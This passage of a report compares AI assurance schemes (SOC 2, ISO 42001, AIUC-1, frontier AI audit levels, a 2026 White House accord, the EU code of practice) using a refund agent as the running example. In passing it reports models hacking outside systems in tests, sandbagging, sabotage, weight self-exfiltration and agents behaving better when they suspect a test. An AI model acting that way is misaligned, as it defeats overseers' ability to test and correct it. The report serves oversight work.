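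Changes to the accountants' rules are unlikely to fix this. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), the AICPA's standards board issued a draft in February 2026 that would strengthen the rules on evidence and risk assessment, but had not issued a final version by August 22. The draft covers how accountants carry out examinations, and the trust services criteria are a separate document, so adopting it would not add a requirement to test an agent.

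### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, wrote a catalog of AI controls called the AI Controls Matrix. It has separate guidance for companies in different roles, so the refund company would follow the guidance for application providers, and the developer of its model would follow different guidance.

Parts of the matrix refer auditors back to older certificates. For a control on meeting legal and other requirements, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for ISO 27001 or SOC 2, among other steps such as reviewing contracts and testing records. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* similarly suggests examining SOC 2 or ISO 42001 reports where they apply. The advice is sensible for this control because a SOC 2 report is relevant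 to whether a company follows security standards.

A buyer may count the same evidence twice. For example, an accountant checks 25 former employees' logins for a SOC 2 report, and a second auditor accepts that report as evidence for an AI control. The buyer then treats the two results as separate reasons to trust the agent, although the second audit may have added no new evidence about the logins.

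The alliance's public registry, STAR, lists companies' security assessments, and STAR for AI adds assessments against the matrix. When STAR for AI launched in 2025, a company could reach the first level by publishing its own answers to a questionnaire, which ISO/IEC would call a declaration. The second level also required an ISO 42001 certificate, which involves an outside auditor but still concerns the organization. The alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommends independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. These repeated assessments are useful for an agent because its behavior can change a great deal when the company replaces the model.

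### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the shop owner wants, because it requires tests of a specific agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The July 15, 2026 release has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. It accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

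Sigman describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The parties first decide which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's evidence and help it fill them. Next, AIUC tests the agent against attacks and other difficult situations. Finally, an outside auditor judges the evidence against the standard. According to *AIUC-1*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

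According to Mindgard, the certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company has to pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. That is more frequent than an annual audit, but if the refund company changes its model the day after a test, the new version could handle customers' emails for about three months before AIUC tests it. Results for one version can be a poor guide to the next, as the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's simulations showed. AIUC-1 partly covers the time between tests by requiring the company to approve major changes and test them internally before deployment.

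Only six of the 51 requirements specifically call for third-party testing. They cover harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), risks the customer defines, resistance to attacks, and tool calls (the agent's requests to other software). The company can meet most of the rest with policies, configurations, logs and other records.

### From requirement to evidence

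The difference between documents and tests is clearest in the requirements on unauthorized actions. B006 requires safeguards that stop an agent from acting beyond its intended scope and privileges. The refund company should restrict the agent to approved services and monitor attempts to go beyond them. It can meet B006 by showing an auditor the settings of its payment software and the resulting alerts, without anyone having to attack the agent.

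D003 adds controls on tool calls. The company should allow only approved functions, check the details of each call, cap transactions and keep a log. The standard doesn't set the size of the cap. It also lists human approval of sensitive actions among the controls a company may adopt, not those it should adopt. An agent can therefore be certified even if no employee ever approves a refund.

D004 requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's scope. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a page in myctrl.tools' online catalog of controls, lists D004 as mandatory. The typical evidence is an evaluation report covering the risks tested, methods, findings and progress of any fixes. The auditor sees a document here too, but someone had to operate the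 agent to produce it.

AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board is an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. AIUC pairs settings, limits and logs under D003 with a test under D004, and asks for a record of the pass mark, the findings and the remaining risk. A shop owner could learn a lot from that record if companies published it.

Requirements on harmful outputs follow the same pattern. C003 requires safeguards against outputs including angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception. The refund company could install a filter that blocks insults and show the auditor how it works. C010 requires outside experts to test for the same outputs at least every quarter, and suggests benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Toxic language is worth testing for, but a refund agent is probably more likely to harm customers by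 falsely telling them their money is on its way. A good test would cover such false statements under deception.

| Requirement | What the company has to show | Document or test |
|---|---|---|
| B006, unauthorized actions | Restrictions on services, and monitoring | Document |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Approved functions, caps and logs | Document |
| D004, testing of tool calls | An outside evaluation at least every three months | Test |
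| C003, harmful outputs | Filters and limits on advice | Document |
| C010, testing for harmful outputs | An outside evaluation at least every three months | Test |

Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. This is only partly right for safety, at least in the July release, because C010 and two similar requirements call for outside tests. It is more accurate for the society domain, which has two requirements, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence for both is the model developer's own test results. A certificate for the refund agent therefore doesn't mean that AIUC independently tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

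### Which claims an AIUC-1 test can support

AIUC-1 provides useful evidence for a containment claim, but how an evaluator reports the results matters. Suppose the evaluator tries 100 times to get a $51 refund from an agent with a $50 limit. The agent refuses 80 times. In the other 20 attempts, it requests the payment, and the payment software blocks every request.

The report could truthfully say that all 100 attacks failed. But only 20 of them tested the payment limit, and the agent gave in to 20% of the attacks. Whether the limit held is relevant to containment, and how often the agent gave in is relevant to alignment. D003's logs should show both, so the evaluator could easily report them separately. If the company later raised the limit to $500, the shop owner would care a lot about the 20%.

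The same thing can happen with C010. If the model insults a customer and a filter removes the insult, the system passes. That is good for the customer, but it isn't evidence that the model is aligned.

AIUC argues that auditors should rely on records of what an agent did, such as its inputs, tool calls and results, and treat the model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. This is good advice for working out what happened to a customer's money, but it is less useful for judging alignment, because an agent's reason for holding back affects what it will do next time. In AISI's simulations, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would look the same in a log of completed actions, although they gave different reasons for holding back.

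The standard also doesn't require evaluators to check whether the agent suspects a test. A refund agent that behaves better when it suspects one could pass every quarterly test and do worse with real customers. Nobody has shown that this is common in customer service agents, and an ordinary email asking for an undeserved refund may not look like a test. Still, the results are better evidence about resistance to outside attackers than about what the model does unprompted.

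Another gap involves refunds that the payment software allows but the shop's policy doesn't. An agent that refunds $40 to someone who bought nothing stays under the limit and uses an approved tool. D004 could catch this as a decision beyond the agent's intended scope. C012 requires tests for extra risks, but only those on a list the company writes itself. The shop owner should check whether that list includes wrong refunds, just as they should check the promises behind a SOC 2 report.

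AIUC-1's confidentiality testing is strongest on leaks through the agent itself. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* notes that the first seven requirements in the data and privacy domain are mandatory, including those on personal data and on keeping each customer's data separate. Sigman lists data leakage among the risks in the technical tests. A SOC 2 report that covers confidentiality may provide better evidence about stolen backups and former employees' logins.

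### Who sets the scope and who bears the losses

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent," so the company seeking certification decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools and data to include. *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit*, published by Fieldguide, which holds the certificate, gives the same warning. A vendor could certify a general chatbot and never test the agent that does the customer's work.

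AIUC seems to agree that scope matters. It told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment should cover the whole system as a customer uses it, including its tools, permissions and human approvals. It also said that a supplier's certificates do not show that a particular customer has set up the system properly. For example, the shop owner could give the certified refund agent access to a second bank account that was not part of the test.

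A more serious criticism concerns AIUC's many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser credits the security researcher Zack Korman with arguing that these roles create conflicts of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

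SOC 2 has a conflict of interest too, because the company normally chooses and pays its accountant, but the AICPA writes the criteria and a separate firm signs the opinion. With ISO 42001, the standard's author, the accreditation body and the certifier are normally separate organizations, and accredited certifiers are barred from consulting on the management systems they certify. AIUC-1's outside auditors are a real safeguard, but they depend on AIUC for their accreditation and for the most important test results.

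AIUC's founders reply that they bear the losses. If AIUC certifies dangerous agents and insures them, claims will cost it money, so it has a reason to be strict. Rating agencies had no similar stake in the bonds they rated.

The reply has some merit, but Mindgard reports that AIUC doesn't pay the claims. It says AIUC designs and prices the insurance for a licensed insurer, which issues the policy and is liable for claims. AIUC earns commission, and may earn more if losses stay low. In a hypothetical example, a company pays $50,000 for a policy, of which AIUC keeps $10,000, plus a $2,500 bonus if there are few claims. If the company's agent then causes an insured loss of $1 million, the insurer pays for the loss and AIUC loses the $2,500 bonus. AIUC could also lose its insurance partner if this happened often, which would hurt it far more, so it still has an incentive to prevent losses, though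 a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

The incentive also applies only to insured losses. A company can get the certificate without buying insurance, and a shop's customers may suffer harm that nobody claims for. Even an insurer that paid every claim would mostly care about how large and frequent the losses are. A $50 limit reduces losses whether or not the model is aligned, so the insurer could reasonably be satisfied with good containment.

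AIUC discloses its commercial interest in certification and acknowledges that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence."

### Two announcements compared with the evidence

On May 6, 2026, Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit and advisory firms, announced that its Field Agents had earned AIUC-1 certification. The announcement is accurate about the product and the certificate. Some of its other statements go well beyond them:

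| Statement in the announcement | What the certification process can support |
|---|---|
| Fieldguide is the first "AI platform" in its category to meet the standard | The certificate is for Field Agents, which may be only part of the platform |
| Schellman conducted the certification | Schellman audited; AIUC ran the technical tests and issued the certificate |
| The agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work | The agents met stated requirements, none of which defines "safe" |
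| AIUC-1 verifies data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention | This is a fair summary of several domains, though documents alone meet many of the requirements |
| The agents meet the bar set by customers' security, legal and procurement teams | AIUC sets the bar; each customer may have a different one |
| AIUC-1 certifies traceability, human oversight and guardrails | Logging and guardrails are central, but several human oversight controls are optional |
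| Testing involves thousands of scenarios and happens at least quarterly | This describes the process well but gives no results |
| The certificate builds on ISO 42001 and SOC 2 | Each of the three has its own object and scope |

Two of the endorsements came from companies involved in the certification. Schellman's chief executive praised the rigor of the testing. AIUC cofounder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors "can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy." Eleven weeks later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should "imply a guarantee of safety." AIUC's later statement is correct, and it also applies to BSI's sales page for the certificate. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the certificate helps show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use.

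KPMG (2026) was more careful in August, when it announced an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent product called aIQ Capture. It said the certificate validated the product's security, reliability and governance controls, which is close to what the process covers. But the announcement also calls KPMG the first Big Four accounting firm "to achieve AIUC-1 certification," which a busy reader could easily take to mean that the certificate covers the firm, or all of its AI.

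KPMG also says the certificate builds on its recent ISO 42001 certification and reinforces its leadership in "trusted and governed AI." An ISO 42001 certificate supports "governed" for the part of the firm it covers. It supports "trusted" much less strongly, because the auditors could issue it without testing aIQ Capture or any other product.

KPMG reports that aIQ Capture underwent more than 900 technical tests, but not how many it passed. If it passed 900 out of 900 tests of the same kind, an evaluator could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests was below about 1 in 300. But the announcement mentions at least four kinds of test: hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. If there were 225 of each and the product passed them all, the evaluator could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 75 for any one kind. The figures would also not carry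 over directly to everyday use, since the tests were meant to be difficult.

A KPMG executive says in the same announcement that organizations need to show that agents "behave as intended under real-world conditions," which amounts to an alignment claim. The executive presents this as a challenge for the industry and doesn't say that the certificate proves it, but a reader who sees the quote next to news of a certificate may conclude that it does.

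### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint service. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

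It makes sense to combine SOC 2, which can cover who has access to customers' emails, with AIUC-1, which can cover what the agent does with them. A shop owner would benefit from a package that examined both for the same product.

"Comprehensive" is harder to justify, because the company makes choices about what each half covers. Suppose its SOC 2 report covers security for the email servers, and its AIUC-1 certificate covers a chatbot that answers questions about delivery times. Unless the joint service requires the two scopes to match, the agent that pays refunds could fall outside both. Even if both covered the agent, the SOC 2 half could leave out processing integrity, and the AIUC-1 half could leave wrong refunds off its list of risks.

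The name may also add to the confusion over terms. Bramwell calls the service an "assurance certification." Earlier in the year, the AICPA's vice president had insisted that SOC 2 is not a certification, and AIUC had told the Financial Stability Board not to treat certification and assurance as the same thing. The shop owner should ask for the scope and results of each half and judge them separately.

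### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Object | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | How often | Claims the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's AI management system | ISO and IEC; the company sets its own risk limits | A certification body audits; the company tests its own AI | Yearly audits | None directly; weak indirect support for all three |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | A company's AI controls, according to its role | Cloud Security Alliance | The company itself, or outside auditors at the higher level | Guidance recommends yearly and after major changes | Depends on the controls; self-assessment alone is weak support |
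| AI additions to SOC 2 | Controls in the system the company describes | AICPA, plus any added criteria | An independent accountant | Usually yearly | Confidentiality; containment if the accountant tests limits on the agent; rarely alignment |
| AIUC-1 | A specified agent system with its tools | AIUC; the company lists some of the risks | AIUC tests the agent; an accredited auditor reviews the evidence | Technical tests quarterly, audit yearly | Containment and leaks through the agent; partial support for alignment |
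| AICPA and AIUC joint offering | A company's system and an agent, which may have different scopes | AICPA and AIUC | Accountants for SOC 2; AIUC and its auditors for AIUC-1 | As for each part, if the usual schedules apply | Those of each part, within its own scope |

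## What outside assessments of frontier AI developers cover

The refund company probably rents the model inside its agent from a large AI developer. That developer's training strongly affects whether the agent tends to pay the right people, but none of the refund company's certificates required an outsider to examine the developer. Outsiders have tested such developers' models for several years, usually briefly and one model at a time. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would bring in external auditors.

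### What a frontier AI audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a way to audit the developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. An auditor would use the developer's non-public information to check its claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC are among the paper's many authors. All four organizations assess AI, so they are not neutral about whether developers need more assessment.

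The proposal has four categories of risk, which only partly match the three claims a company might make by calling an agent "safe":

| Risk category | Example | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses the model to carry out a cyberattack | Alignment, if the developer intended the model to refuse |
| Unintended behavior | An agent permanently deletes critical files | Alignment, containment or both |
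| Information security | A thief copies the model's weights or customers' data | Confidentiality |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | None of the three |

The second category, unintended behavior, matters most to the shop owner. An auditor could rate this risk low either because the model rarely attempts anything harmful or because filters and permissions stop it when it does. Brundage and colleagues accept both reasons, since strong controls can keep the risk low even if a model has worrying tendencies. That is sensible when assessing the developer's own product. But if the refund company rents the model without those filters, only the first reason still applies to its agent.

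The proposal also warns of "abstraction errors", in which someone treats an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company as true of the whole. Such errors miscategorize the object of the audit. For example, an auditor might examine the best-known product and miss an internal version with wider permissions, or the developer might loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might also still contribute to harm when it runs as an agent with many tools.

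The fourth way involves only security. A developer can protect its public product well but leave the model's stored weights exposed, and the product's protections don't apply to a stolen copy. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

One proposal is to audit the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware is included partly because a developer that cannot account for its computing power may be training or running models the auditor doesn't know about.

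### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can't examine all of this in a few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how confident an auditor is. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
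| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
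| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, hardware and buildings, at short notice, by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's statements for anything the auditor can't test. The example conclusion is worded negatively, like an accountant's limited assurance, and applies to one system for a short time. The proposal recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier AI and lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples.

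AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, checks that the model under test is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The January 2026 paper predicted that this level would become feasible by the middle of the year if developers invested in protecting their secrets during audits.

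The two upper levels were further off. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditors, and a certificate weakens automatically when the company makes an important change. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and the paper suggests that governments might need it to check a US-China agreement on AI safety. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again if investment came soon.

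An AAL describes how sure an auditor is of its conclusions, so an auditor could give a high AAL to a finding that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

The higher levels also mainly improve the auditor's ability to catch the company in a mistake or a lie. This helps less with alignment, because a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test can mislead both an honest developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques could remain even at AAL-3. The higher levels allow work on this problem, including research into the model's internal workings, but access doesn't guarantee that the research will succeed. None of the four example conclusions is about alignment. An auditor could write one that is, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a high level includes one.

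### How one level can cover unequal evidence

Suppose auditors spend six months at the developer whose model the refund company uses. They test security by trying to reach the stored weights from 40 staff accounts that should not have access, and every attempt fails. They also check the access logs and find nothing wrong. They test behavior by running 2,000 scenarios in which the model could harm someone. It causes no harm in any of them, but it identifies 1,900 of them as possible tests. With no failures in the other 100, the auditors can rule out only a failure rate above about 3%.

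The auditors could have used AAL-2 access and methods to assess both the security and alignment claims, and put that single label on their report. Suppose they privately thought the security claim was 95% likely to be true and the alignment claim 60%. The chance that both are true would then be at most 60%. A reader who applied "moderate assurance" equally to both claims would be too doubtful about security and too confident about alignment.

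Someone who sees only a single level can therefore miss the difference. Buyers of Windows 2000 had a similar problem, because they could learn little from its assurance level 4 rating without knowing the requirements behind it.

This kind of imbalance seems likely because auditors have fuller criteria for security. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with developers' policies, two US state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Information security was the only category that all of them covered fully. The developers' policies and the state laws only partly covered unintended behavior.

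The proposal has some protection against this. Reports would follow a standard structure that includes the scope and reasoning as well as the level, and auditors would list the assumptions behind their findings. The proposal also suggests using higher levels for risks that worry people more, which would fit well with giving security and behavior separate levels. However, it describes each audit as having one level, and that level is the part of the report most likely to end up on a badge.

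### Outside assessments before the accord

The assessments that developers had allowed by January 2026 were mostly narrower than the proposed audits. Brundage and colleagues describe them as one-off and focused on technical systems, often on the model alone. Assessors seldom examined a developer's safeguards or safety culture. Testing the model can produce evidence about alignment, but assessors would have to attack the boundaries around the developer's agents to check a containment claim, and test who can access customers' data to check a confidentiality claim.

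METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was broader than most because it examined the developer's own assessment of a risk. Sabotage here means a model deliberately undermining the people it works for, so the review mainly concerns alignment. It would also concern containment if Anthropic's argument relied on safeguards to stop such a model.

Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it without OpenAI's filters, so evidence about the model itself matters more to them than evidence about the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Both have the expertise to do this well, but they compete for the same customers.

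According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually share private information with outside assessors under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Readers of a favorable report may therefore be unable to tell what the developer kept out of scope or asked the assessor to leave out.

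Delays in publishing matter because findings about a model are most useful while people still use it. If a developer asked for an eight-week delay and replaced the model after six weeks, customers would read about a model they no longer had. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes how AI systems are also changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

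METR's own SOC 2 report could also confuse readers. It gives developers some reason to trust METR with their secrets, but it is not evidence that METR's findings about their models are correct.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

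Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company runs internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
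2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer includes alignment, and its wording on hacking could also cover containment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached outside systems during testing. AISI's July test had caused similar problems.

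In the third layer, though, the outsider assesses the controls. Suppose a developer has software that scans its agents' activity and alerts staff to any attack on an outside system. An auditor plants 50 fake attacks, and the software catches them all. It has also caught 30 real attempts by the model that month. The auditor can truthfully report that detection operates as intended, although the 30 attempts are strong evidence against the model's alignment.

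The developer would still have to respond to those attempts under the second and fourth layers. The fourth layer is valuable because detecting a problem doesn't help if managers ignore it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

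According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence that the technology was operating as intended. An auditor's finding under the third layer supports a narrower claim, that the controls are operating as intended, and treating the two claims as equivalent would be miscategorization.

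Customers could also easily misread "cybersecurity" as protection of their own data. In the first layer, the word seems to mean attacks that a model could carry out or help with, and none of the four layers mentions customers' data or the theft of model weights.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to several on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The list includes SpaceX, another Musk company, where the September reports had xAI.

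The companies set no deadline for the auditors. An auditor hired on December 31 might also have to wait a month for the standards for judging the controls, unless the company already had some. Because the standards are internal, each company will largely write its own criteria, much as it would choose its own risk limits under ISO 27001.

### Who may assess the developers

Desai (2026), chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore bring in experts with wide access and freedom to publish, another could hire the consultants who designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Desai also warns that if an assessment leaves out major risks, customers might mistake its limited findings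 for a broader endorsement.

Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells AI assurance services. Schellman audited Fieldguide's agents for AIUC-1, and the article praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC. Two of Desai's suggested remedies, accreditation and minimum qualifications, would probably favor established firms like Schellman over small research groups. This is a reason to be careful about the remedies, but the objection is still sound. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) also notes that the pact names no auditors and isn't legally binding.

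The accord also has no equivalent of an AAL, so the third layer could mean a three-week review or a permanent team with access to everything. The reported text of the four layers doesn't require an assessor to publish anything, and the assessor's reports go to the board committee. A developer could probably count an outside evaluator of its models toward the third layer, because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator". But a test of what a model can do, for example, would not by itself show whether the developer's controls operate as intended.

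Supporters of the accord see it as the industry taking responsibility without waiting for a law. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg also presents the layers of audits and controls as a way to build public confidence.

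The best argument for the accord is probably that it got six competitors to make the same commitments quickly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards, so they can add definitions later. They also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. A strict definition of a qualified assessor might have excluded people who understand models well but have never worked as auditors. The December deadlines strengthen the argument a little, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired anyone. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

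These are good reasons to prefer the accord to no commitment, but they don't answer Desai's objection, because customers will see claims of independent assessment before anyone has settled what that requires. The signatories themselves disagreed about how much the accord had achieved, and Amodei called it only "a start".

### Safety and security in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates safety from security more clearly. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter for the most advanced models has separate commitments on safety mitigations and security mitigations.

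The safety commitment protects people from what a model might do or help someone else do. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it to a few users first. The security commitment protects the model, mainly by preventing people from stealing its weights or releasing them without permission. The developer has to state which attackers, including insiders, its security should withstand.

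Under this division, a developer can't meet the safety commitment by encrypting its weights or the security commitment by training the model to be polite. An assessor who follows the code therefore has to consider evidence of safety and evidence of security separately, which would prevent the worst of the confusion that a single assurance level allows.

The division still doesn't match the three claims exactly. Safety mitigations include both training a model to refuse harmful requests, which is meant to improve alignment, and filtering its output, which is a form of containment. The security commitment covers the confidentiality of the model's weights, so it gives the shop owner little evidence about the confidentiality of customers' emails. Under the same commitment, a model that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere counts as an insider threat, so that part of security is a containment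 problem.

The code also calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the most advanced models, except when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. These evaluations concern the risks a model poses, so a favorable one would be relevant to the safety commitment but would provide little evidence about whether a thief could get access to the model's weights.

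Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding and began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and those that don't have to show it another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

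## How to write claims so that they stay separate

The EU's code of practice requires developers to account for safety and security separately. The refund company could similarly replace the word "safe" on its website with one claim each about confidentiality, containment and alignment. Each claim needs enough detail for a reader to tell which evidence belongs to it.

### A claim form with eight fields

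No standards body prescribes the form below. It is a synthesis of practices that accountants, safety engineers and AI evaluators already use.

| Field | What the company writes | A mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The product, the model version and the settings | Reading a company's certificate as a certificate for its agent |
| Property claimed | One property, worded so that an observation could refute it | Calling an agent "safe" |
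| Source of harm | Who or what could cause the harm, and by what access | Trusting Windows 2000 on the open internet |
| Environment and permissions | Where the object runs, and what it can read and do | Testing an agent with one bank account and giving it two |
| Evidence | Each test or inspection, who did it, when, and the result | Treating a signed review as a good result |
| Level of assurance | How sure the assessor is of this claim | Applying one level to security and behavior alike |
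| Events that end the claim | Changes, incidents and dates after which nobody should rely on it | Relying on last quarter's test after a change of model |
| Exclusions | What nobody examined, and known weaknesses in the evidence | Assuming that an accountant tested a carved-out supplier |

These fields draw most on accounting. A SOC 2 report describes the system, lists each test with its result and identifies carved-out subcontractors, so it already has versions of the fields for object, evidence and exclusions. Kim and colleagues also drew on accounting for their template for AI assurance reports. The fields for the source of harm and the environment follow Common Criteria protection profiles like the one for Windows 2000. The field for the level of assurance follows the accountants' two levels and the AI Assurance Levels. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about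 robots, similarly ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, robot body, environment, authority structure and body of evidence.

Safety engineers record "defeaters", reasons an argument might fail, and these belong under exclusions. One example in *Defeater Cards* (2026) is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim, which is what this report calls miscategorization. *Defeater Cards* also recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater, so that a reviewer can check them.

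The field for events that end a claim comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An agent can also change without a new release. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a memory is not the same test subject from one week to the next. The refund company might not update its software for two months while the agent stores notes on thousands of complaints. One method in the paper is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified, replay a sample of live inputs through it, and compare the results with what the deployed agent did. The company could state in advance how large a difference would end the claim.

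The same evidence can support different claims depending on details of the environment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. An evaluator starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. The 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, which the test can't check.

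### Which evidence counts for which claim

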